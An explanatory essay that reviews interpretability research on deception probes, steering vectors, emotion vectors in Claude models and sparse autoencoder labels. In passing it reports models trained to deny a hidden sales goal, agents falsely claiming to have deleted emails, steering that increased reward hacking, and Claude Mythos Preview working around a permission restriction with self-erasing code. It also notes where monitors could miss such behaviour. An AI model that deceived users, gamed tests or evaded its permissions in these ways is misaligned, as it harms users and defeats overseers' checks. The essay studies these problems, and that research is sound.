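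A change of context can also make it unclear whether a detector has failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, their probe caught 94 per cent of these denials. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, it caught 2 per cent of denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model, which they had trained to behave normally with free customers, may not "believe" it has the goal in that context. If so, the probe may be right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free-customer prompt would miss the problem.

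### High scores and few detections

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 honest turns and 10 deceptive ones, and each deceptive turn scores higher than 980 of the honest turns but lower than the other 20. The AUROC is 0.98. If the engineer allows false alarms on at most 1 per cent of honest turns, the probe catches none of the deceptive turns, because the 20 highest scores all belong to honest turns. If the limit is 2 per cent, the probe can catch all 10.

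Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report a similar pattern in agents working with simulated email, shopping and payment services. Some agents gave users false reports, for example by claiming to have deleted emails when they had deleted none. A probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, and its detections depended heavily on the threshold:

| False alarms allowed per ordinary turn | False reports caught, out of 37 |
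|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

These percentages are rough because there were only 37 positive cases. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, and each turn is another chance for a false alarm, so a monitor may well need the strict threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. They set their thresholds using the honest steps in the test itself, which a deployed monitor could not do.

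Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini, the agent that made the false reports, through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. A language model labeled each report by comparing it with the record of what the agent had seen and done, without judging intent. The probe can therefore help find misleading reports, but its score cannot measure Gemini's intention to mislead.

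### What would justify the word

Chughtai, who worked on the 2025 probes, later examined with Smith and Nanda what it would take to test them properly. Their paper, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably doing something similar. A poker player who bluffs, however, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would act differently if that belief changed. To show that a model is deceptive in this sense, researchers have to vary what its audience believes and check that its behaviour changes accordingly.

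Researchers also need evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is difficult to get because a prompt can change the belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and they think its belief may really have changed. When another prompt cast Gemini as a guard who had to hide a security breach from the president, it included stage directions in its false assurance, as one would in fiction.

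Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once they remove the pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. These criteria are reasonable grounds for the term "knowing falsehood" but not enough for "deception", since people can deceive with true statements and say false things without trying to fool anyone.

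A probe for deception would have to distinguish falsehoods meant to mislead from other falsehoods. Suppose a model says the same false sentence to one listener who will believe it and to another who knows it is a joke. A falsehood probe should give both cases a high score, while a deception probe should give a high score only to the first. The 2025 probes failed this test because they also gave high scores to sarcasm and recitation.

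Even a probe that passed would not show that the model acts on what the probe reads. Gupta and colleagues would treat claims about intent as unsupported unless interventions test what causes the behaviour. Jayabahu intervened on the model that always lied to rivals, adding to its activations the direction of the probe that read the true bit perfectly. At the layers and strengths tested, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

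## Vectors that change behaviour when added to a model

Steering often works, although Jayabahu could not make a lying model truthful by pushing its activations along the direction of an accurate probe. Researchers add αv to the activation at a chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. They usually do this at every token from some point in the text onwards, and the later layers then compute with the altered activations.

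One way to get v is to collect a model's activations on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, then subtract the second mean from the first, so that v = μ₁ − μ₀. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) used 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. In one pair for formality, the first prompt asks for a professional email about a company's quarter, and the second asks for a text message to a friend about the same quarter. The resulting vector contains whatever differs on average between the two prompts in each pair, which includes formality but may also include the difference between emails and text messages, or between colleagues and friends.

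The other way is to train v. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts v, starting from all zeros, until the steered model does better at some task. This doesn't require a contrast or a label, so the finished vector comes with no description of what it does.

### One vector that raises mathematics scores

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors of this second kind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and on the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions and a program checked the answers. Training then adjusted the vector to make solutions with above-average scores for that problem more likely and the others less likely. They trained one vector at a time, each at a single layer, to see what each layer could contribute. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over six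 mathematics benchmarks.

| What training adjusted | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| One vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| One vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| One vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All the weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, the last-layer vector closes 51 per cent of the gap between no training and full training, calculated as (29.4 − 14.3) / (43.8 − 14.3). The vector consists of a few thousand numbers, while full training adjusts about seven billion.

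These scores come from sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Unlucky draws cause mistakes, so a vector could raise the score just by making the model's choices less random. When the model always takes its most probable token instead, Qwen scores 24.8 with no vector and 38.7 with the last-layer vector, which helps to rule out this explanation for Qwen. Llama scores 21.5 and 21.6, so its last-layer vector seems to add nothing without sampling.

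The vector is small, takes little compute and raises the scores, but its few thousand numbers don't explain how it raises them. Until someone works that out, the vector is another part of the model to explain. Someone who thinks interpretability needs only a useful effect could accept the vector without that explanation.

### Starting the answer with "To"

The last layer is the easiest place to look for an explanation because no later layer processes the result. The model multiplies its final activation by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside a normalisation step just before this, adding s to the activation gives

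W(h + s) = Wh + Ws,

so the vector adds the same fixed bonus to each token's score at every position in the text. Sinii and colleagues computed these bonuses and found that the vector for Qwen was most closely aligned with the token "To".

A fixed bonus can still have different effects at different positions. If only one token gets a bonus of 3, its probability rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent, but from 0.01 per cent it rises to only 0.2 per cent. The bonus matters mainly where the token was already a plausible choice. Sinii and colleagues measured the changes in probability on 1,000 problems and found the largest increases for "To", almost all at the first token of the answer.

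This suggested that the vector improved the scores largely by getting the model to begin its response with "To". They tested this without the vector by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and letting the original model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75 per cent of the vector's gain.

This experiment explains much more than the steering did, because it tests a specific hypothesis about what a previously unlabelled vector changes. It does not explain a quarter of the gain, or why solutions that begin with "To" are more often correct. Perhaps the word tends to open a worked solution ("To find the area, ...") instead of a bare answer, but the prefix test does not show this.

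In Llama, the last-layer vector mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word, although it did not align strongly with any one token. Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved the original model, and this prefix did better than the vector when the model always took its most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector is still applied after the first word and disturbs the later steps.

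### Moving back through the layers

A vector added at the next-to-last layer passes through one more layer before the output. That layer applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a small network that processes each token separately. To find out which part matters, Sinii and colleagues added the trained vector at different points within the layer.

Adding it after the whole layer gave Qwen only about as much improvement as the last-layer vector. If they added it after attention but before the small network, it kept more than half of its gain, so the small network does much of the work. The rest of the gain came through one attention head, and even there the vector did not change which tokens the head attended to. A head outputs a weighted average of what it reads from each token, with weights aⱼ that sum to 1. If every token's contribution xⱼ shifts by the same vector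 s, then

Σ aⱼ(xⱼ + s) = Σ aⱼxⱼ + s,

and the output shifts by s whatever the weights are. (The head also multiplies everything by a matrix, which doesn't affect the argument.) The head therefore passes on a fixed vector, as if someone had added it after attention. Sinii and colleagues checked this by training a new vector at that point, which did at least as well as the original.

They found that, besides "To", the vector favoured words for ongoing work, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", as well as newlines and the marks that begin a comment in Python code. They suspect that these changes help by keeping the model from ending its answer too early and encouraging it to reason in code, but they didn't test this the way they had tested "To".

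The explanation for Llama is less complete. Adding the vector after attention kept about 70 per cent of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after attention did about as well as the original (19.9 against 20.1). The original may therefore bypass attention, or it may act through several heads together.

Sinii and colleagues did not work out how the most effective single vectors, which are in the middle layers, operate. They did rule out one simple explanation, that a vector added early turns into the vector training would find for a later layer as it passes through the network. In Qwen, the change caused by the vector at layer 14 had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one for layer 20. The earlier vectors also did not all reproduce the last-layer vector's effect. By the end of the network, the average changes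 they caused were similar to one another, with cosines of at least 0.75, but had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the change from the last-layer vector.

Even a full description of a middle-layer vector would not be enough, because the same vector can do different things in different networks. Vectors trained on the basic version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the gain that its own vectors gave. But vectors from the mathematics version of the 7B model made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

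### Many vectors with the same effect

The vectors made by subtracting averages come with labels, and researchers often say that such a vector represents formality or truthfulness. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that successful steering cannot justify this, because many other vectors would steer the model in the same way. Let o(h) be the model's output scores and let J be the matrix of their rates of change, so that each entry says how fast one score changes with one entry of h. Suppose n is a vector in the null space of J, which means that Jn = 0. Then, for small α,

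o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

o(h + α(v + n)) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

To first order, adding n to the steering vector changes nothing.

In the three-unit network from the first section, different vectors can change the output by the same amount. The output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, so J = (0, 2, 1). Adding v = (0, 0, 1) to the activation raises the output by 1. The vector n = (0, 1, −2) is in the null space of J, since 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. Adding v + n = (0, 1, −1) therefore also raises the output by 1, even though it lowers unit 3 and v raises it.

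Leaving out n and choosing the shortest vector with the right effect can still give a vector that relies on a unit the network never uses. In this network, the shortest vector that raises the output by 1 is (0, 0.4, 0.2). It relies mostly on unit 2, which is 0 on every real input.

The proof has a gap when applied to a language model. The model has more output scores than entries in its activation, so the null space of J may contain only the zero vector. J also changes between prompts, and n would have to be in its null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null space is large because activations vary substantially in only a few directions. On 200 prompts, they counted about 60 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

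However, the directions in which activations vary may not be the ones that affect the output. In the three-unit network, the output is most sensitive to unit 2, but this method would place that unit in the null space because it never varies. The sample is also small. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, however many the network has. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the two spaces are the same.

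A weaker form of their conclusion holds even without a null space. Suppose researchers judge a vector v only by how much it raises one average score, such as a classifier's rating of formality. Let g be the gradient of that average with respect to the added vector. To first order, the score changes by α times g·v, so researchers can add any vector perpendicular to g to v without changing the score. In Llama, that leaves 4,095 independent directions. The steered texts might differ in many other ways, but a formality score alone cannot identify one vector as the representation of formality.

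### Testing the equivalence

Venkatesh and Kurapath also report experiments that seem to show the stronger result. They steered both models for five traits and had classifiers rate the texts. Then they added a random orthogonal vector to v (one whose dot product with v is zero) and compared the ratings on 100 new prompts. They measured the difference in standard deviations and counted anything under 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

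The random vectors all had length 1, but the paper does not give the length of v. If v also has length 1, adding the random vector turns it by 45 degrees, and the result is striking. But if v has length 10, it turns by less than 6 degrees and becomes half a per cent longer, so the two vectors are almost the same. The paper's tables also give no effect size for v compared with no steering. If v barely changed a classifier's rating for some trait, v plus a random vector would easily match it.

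A similar doubt applies to a comparison of v with a second vector, the direction in which the activations vary most. The two had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their ratings never differed by more than about 0.25. The calculation of such a direction does not determine its sign, so one could equally well have used the opposite vector, which to first order has the opposite effect. The similar ratings may therefore mean that neither vector had much effect.

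In another experiment, with prompts like those used to make the vectors, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but more noise makes a given difference look smaller when it is measured in standard deviations.

One of their tests did use vectors of equal length. It compared how much the output scores changed after adding an orthogonal vector v⊥ to v with how much they changed after replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The first change was smaller in every case. In Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second, and Venkatesh and Kurapath treat ratios below 1 as evidence that orthogonal vectors disturb the output less.

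A ratio like this follows from geometry alone, whatever the network does with its activations. If all the vectors have length L, adding v⊥ moves the activation by L. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost orthogonal to v, so replacing v with it moves the activation by √(L² + L²), or √2 times L. The ratio of the two distances is 1/√2, about 0.71.

The ratios for Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, because v changed Llama's output more than a random vector of the same length did. Geometry largely accounts for this too. If v changes the scores by a distance A, v⊥ changes them by B, and the two changes are at right angles, then replacing v with a random vector should change the scores by √(A² + B²). For formality in Llama, A was 119.1 and B was 64.4, so the formula predicts 135.4, and the measured value was 136.6. The formula comes within about 7 per cent of the measured value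 in nine of the ten cases.

In the same measurements, the orthogonal vectors v⊥ changed Qwen's output scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have changed them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that adding a random vector changes the scores in no consistent direction, so its effects on a trait average out. This is plausible, since a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including g, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that such vectors look the same to someone who checks a single trait.

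At two middle layers of Qwen, Sinii and colleagues trained a second vector that had to be orthogonal to the first, and then a third orthogonal to both. Each new vector did worse than the one before. This shows that there are limits to how freely one can choose a vector, but it doesn't refute the null-space argument, which concerns additions to a working vector and doesn't imply that an orthogonal substitute exists. They also cite an earlier finding of more than 800 orthogonal vectors that made a model write code, so the number of alternatives may depend on how demanding the behaviour is.

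Different vectors do not always work through different mechanisms. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors trained in different ways act through largely the same components, even though their cosine similarities are only 0.10 to 0.42.

### Directions that predict and directions that control

Researchers often steer towards a concept using the direction of a probe for it, but this can go wrong. Suppose one entry of an activation is h₁ = c + e and another is h₂ = e, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and e is a large fluctuation unrelated to the concept. The fluctuation averages out, so the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it is (1, 0). However, h₁ alone predicts the concept poorly because e obscures c. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers c exactly, since h₁ − h₂ = c, but adding that direction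 to the activation also changes h₂, which doesn't depend on the concept.

Adding (1, 0) is better for steering because it changes the activation just as the concept itself would. Adding (1, −1) also lowers h₂, which the probe uses only to cancel the noise. The concept never affects h₂, so that part of the change may be wasted or disruptive.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap in three language models for truthfulness and sentiment. They computed a series of directions, ranging from one that corrects heavily for variation within each class, as the probe in the example does, to the plain difference of means. They tested each direction as a probe and as a steering vector. Stronger steering usually has more effect, so they set the strength of each vector so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated Wikipedia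 sentences by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe and the best steering vector were different vectors, and the steering vector was closer to the difference of means. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But on questions about common misconceptions, the best probes for truthfulness shifted the models towards the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did.

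The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect than the difference of means. Much of this seems to come from using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, though the best probe and the best steering vector still differed.

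*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar gap for Llama 3.1 8B when its instructions conflict, for example over whether to answer in plain text or in a structured format. The direction that best separated the two kinds of case raised the study's main measure of success only from 0.132 to 0.156, and made the model refuse and repeat itself. An average of four separate probes raised that measure to 0.530. Some probe directions therefore steer well, as they did in Othello-GPT, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction will.

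Jayabahu's probe direction may also have been a poor choice for steering, so the failure to make the lying model truthful is only weak evidence that the model does not use the true bit.

Sadeghi and Becker also made vectors for "unknown" by comparing questions a model could not answer correctly with questions it could. Steering with these vectors made the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model had given inconsistent wrong answers, these replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random vector with the same side effect. On questions where it had kept giving the same wrong answer, they rose by only 2 to 5 points.

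In 68 to 92 per cent of the "unknown" examples, the model was already going to say that it didn't know. The experiment therefore does not show whether the vector represents that the model lacks the knowledge, as the label suggests, or that it is about to decline to answer.

### What the emotion vectors stand for

The same difficulty arises in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations on its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on neutral text, because unrelated properties of a text could influence the vectors.

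The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the prompts differed only in how many milligrams of a painkiller the user reported taking. The activations along the vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

To test whether the model uses what the vectors measure, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings, and those that activated "hostile" had low ones. They then added a vector while the model was reading the description of an activity. Adding "blissful" raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its original correlation with the ratings (r = 0.85).

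They call the broader phenomenon "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause the model to express itself and behave like a person influenced by an emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. The preference experiment is good evidence that activity along these vectors affects the model's choices. It is weaker evidence that the vectors represent emotions, and critics have proposed several other interpretations.

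Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the evidence ordinary word associations could explain. He represented each story by the average of its static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The original stories were not public, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same instructions, which forbade naming the emotion. The averages distinguished each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, even though no language model had processed the stories.

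Stories about grief evidently share vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears, so Claude's emotion vectors responding to the right stories shows little about how abstract the vectors are. The painkiller test is harder to explain by shared vocabulary, because only a number changes. Barenholtz excludes the steering results from the comparison.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts that steering works but disputes what the vectors represent. On this view, the model represents its situation, including how many options are left, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters will partly capture the situation of running out of options. Steering along that vector would then change behaviour because it is correlated with the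 representation of the situation, which is what affects behaviour.

Peiris draws on experiments with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat in this way more often, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but this time the writing was visibly agitated and used capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation drove the cheating, strengthening it should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. The argument has some force against a definition that includes patterns of expression, but people can act out of desperation without showing it.

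The second line of evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent, while adding vectors for negative emotions made them less frequent. A vector for the personality trait perfectionism also reduced them. Peiris suggests that the negative emotions and the trait both put the model into a situation that calls for care. This explanation is simpler than a separate one for each emotion, but it risks fitting almost any result, which is a risk Peiris also sees in the rival view. Unless someone specifies the situations and their effects in advance, one can usually find a situation that fits what the model did.

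*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that Anthropic's study shows a model has learned to represent emotion concepts, but gives no evidence that these representations reorganise the model's processing as emotions do in animals, by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and changing motivation. By that standard, a change in the model's preferences is not enough to establish a functional emotion.

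Peiris proposes a test that uses episodes Anthropic has already studied. In one, Mythos Preview worked around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. Anthropic analysed the episode with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary that researchers can also use for steering. It found that features labelled as concealment were active, but it did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If those were flat while the concealment features were active, they would be missing something important about the episode, and a monitor based on them could miss similar behaviour.

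A flat result would not settle what the "desperate" vector represents when it does respond. In the stories used to make it, the emotion and the situation of having no options left nearly always occur together, just as the true bit and the model's answer always agreed in Jayabahu's ally trials. Separating them would take texts that contain only one of the two, such as a character who calmly accepts having no options left and another who is desperate despite having many. A stronger response to the second character would give the emotional label some support, while a stronger response to the first would mean the vector mostly tracks the situation. Researchers could then make a vector from each kind of character, steer the model with each, and compare which leads to more cheating.

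## Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

Probes and differences of means start with a concept the researcher has chosen, such as truth or desperation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from activations alone, and a person or a language model then decides what each one stands for. Anthropic's finding that features labelled as concealment were active in Mythos Preview therefore depends on the SAE having found directions the model uses, and on the labels describing them correctly.

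### How an SAE learns its features

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, the guess that a network represents far more concepts than its activations have entries. The network would do this by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. An activation x would then be roughly a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ... + aₘfₘ, where the fⱼ are the concepts' directions and nearly all of the amounts aⱼ are zero. An SAE is trained to estimate the directions from many examples of x.

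An encoder first turns x into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry zⱼ is either zero or positive. It measures how active feature j is on this input. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Dz + c = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ + c.

Here dⱼ, the j-th column of D, is the direction of feature j. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

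L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest entries of z. In the main experiments of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder turns an activation of 2,304 numbers into a list of 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at once.

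Neither term depends on whether a feature is understandable. Suppose a network has one direction for plurals, f₁, and a perpendicular one for animals, f₂, both of length 1. On the word "dogs", the activation is f₁ + f₂. An SAE with a separate entry for each concept needs an activity of 1 on both, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with one entry for plural animals, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs an activity of √2. Its reconstruction is just as good, and its penalty is about 1.41λ. These figures assume that every dⱼ has length 1, as SAEs usually require. If plural animals are common enough in the training text, having the combined entry lowers the loss, even if every later layer processes plurals and animals separately.

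Researchers hope that the dictionary with the lowest training loss will mostly match the concepts the model uses. Early results were encouraging because the SAE learned features for DNA sequences and legal language that researchers had not specified in advance.

### How a feature gets its label

A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of entries, so a language model usually writes the labels. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and asked GPT-4o mini to briefly describe what the passages had in common. They then gave a separate copy of the model the description and 100 other passages. Half of these activated the feature to varying degrees, and half were random passages that did not. The model predicted which passages activated the feature, and the label's score was the share it got right.

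Researchers call this kind of test "detection". A stricter variant, "fuzzing", highlights particular tokens in each passage, and the judge has to tell whether the feature was active on them. In both tests, language models write and grade the labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that nobody has a correct set of labels to check either step against.

A label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a feature is active on numbers in recipes, just before a unit of measurement, and makes "grams", "cups" or "ml" more likely as the next word. The passages that activate it most are all recipes, so the language model labels it "cooking recipes". In the detection test, all 50 activating passages are recipes and almost none of the random ones are. A judge who looks for recipes therefore gets nearly everything right, and the label scores close to 1.

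A harder test would reveal that the label is too broad. If the 50 non-activating passages were recipe introductions without quantities, the judge would wrongly expect the feature to be active in all of them, and the score would fall to 0.5. Fuzzing would also reveal the problem, because the label "cooking recipes" doesn't help the judge choose between a highlighted number and a highlighted verb.

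Suppose a second attempt produces the label "numbers in recipes", which passes both tests. The label is still wrong about what the feature does, because amplifying the feature produces units of measurement rather than more numbers. None of these tests changes anything inside the model, so the label would get the same score even if no later layer used the feature, as with unit 1 in the three-unit network.

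### Similar scores for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested label scores the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the activations of several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. Another replaced every trained weight with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. A third kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything else.

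A larger language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. The scores for random and trained networks were similar in many settings, and the curves overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

Labels for a random network can be accurate because its input is already orderly. If a word's embedding is a sparse sum of directions, x = Fa, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives

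Rx = (RF)a.

Only the directions have changed, not the amounts a, so an SAE can still find an entry active on one particular word. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random non-linear layers can preserve or strengthen this structure.

They tested this account on a version of the trained model that replaced a word's embedding with new random noise each time the word occurred. The activations then no longer identified the word, and the label scores fell nearly to chance. So the scores do measure a real connection between text and activations, but a network can have such a connection without being trained.

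The same experiments also contain evidence in favour of SAEs. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. One would expect this rise if features in later layers represent something more abstract than a word. The average label score did not reflect this difference between trained and random models because "the word *however*" can be as accurate a label as "sentences that concede a point".

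Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, since it was consistently high in the version that used noise for embeddings, where there was nothing to find. A feature that is active on many different tokens and has an accurate label is better evidence of learning than a feature with only one of these properties. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that high average scores are not enough, and accept that SAEs may capture much that random networks lack.

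### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with the middle of Gemma 2 2B and built three baselines:

- The first fixes every decoder direction dⱼ at a random value. Training can still adjust the encoder, so it can learn when to use each direction.
- The second also starts with random decoder directions but lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder trains freely.
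- The third fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so chance determines which inputs activate a feature most. Training can still set the threshold above which the feature counts as active, and can adjust the decoder.

The table compares them with a fully trained SAE of the same design, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features over a batch of inputs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
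|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder held near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first column gives the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. For the second column, the researchers chose a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and found the feature whose average activity differed most between texts with and without it. They then trained a probe on that one feature, where guessing scores 0.5. For the third, they encoded a word such as "Paris", swapped some of its feature values for those of "Tokyo", and let the model continue from the decoded result. They used training to select which features to swap. The score is the average of how well the swap changes the intended fact (the country) and how well it leaves other facts unchanged (such as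 the language people speak there).

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its starting values had a label score of 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on labels, probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), so a good score on any of these tests doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

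The conclusion about certification is sound, but "match" is too strong. No single baseline reaches all three figures. Across two designs and three places in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The baselines that came close on label and probing scores had fully trained encoders. Both scores depend only on the encoder, which alone determines whether a feature is active. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had labels scoring above 0.7, and the probing score exceeded guessing by 0.14 instead of 0.22. A random encoder still does surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since for almost any topic, a few of the 73,728 random features will track it by luck.

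Editing does depend on the decoder, but training can change a direction that stays near its start more than the name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is perpendicular to r and can be chosen by training. If u points towards some concept, the vector has a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in this space would usually have a cosine of only about 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the coefficient of u to 0.31, but the editing score falls only from 0.73 to 0.68, so a modest amount of learning seems to help editing a lot.

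With a fully fixed decoder, the editing score is 0.55, only slightly better than changing nothing. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0 for changing the intended fact and about 1 for leaving the others alone, which averages to 0.5. One failed baseline on Llama 3 8B scored about the same, 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and its features were useless for probing. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53 on that model and 0.51 at a later layer of Gemma, so editing results from those two places can hardly distinguish good features from bad ones. In the middle of Gemma, where trained SAEs clearly succeeded, completely random directions mostly failed.

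In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time to make each activation. They then trained SAEs with the same number of entries as there were directions. When some directions were far more common than others, as concepts in real text are, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

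A direction that appears three times in a million examples contributes almost nothing to the variance, so an autoencoder can miss it and still reconstruct well. Rarity cannot explain the results of another version of the experiment, in which all directions were equally common. There BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well whether it finds almost none of the right features or nearly all of them. TopK's success may not carry over to language models, where its baselines came about as close to its trained version as the other designs' baselines did to theirs.

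It is easy to slide from "this score cannot certify a feature" to "there are no features". Suppose that 90 per cent of genuine features pass some test and 87 per cent of meaningless ones pass it too. Passing multiplies the odds that a feature is genuine by 0.90/0.87, or about 1.03. If the odds were 9 to 1 before the test, they are 9.3 to 1 after it, and if they were 1 to 9, they barely move either. The test is uninformative whichever is true. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines next to any new design and reporting the gap on each score. (They did not test transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate part of a network's computation.)

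### One label for many features

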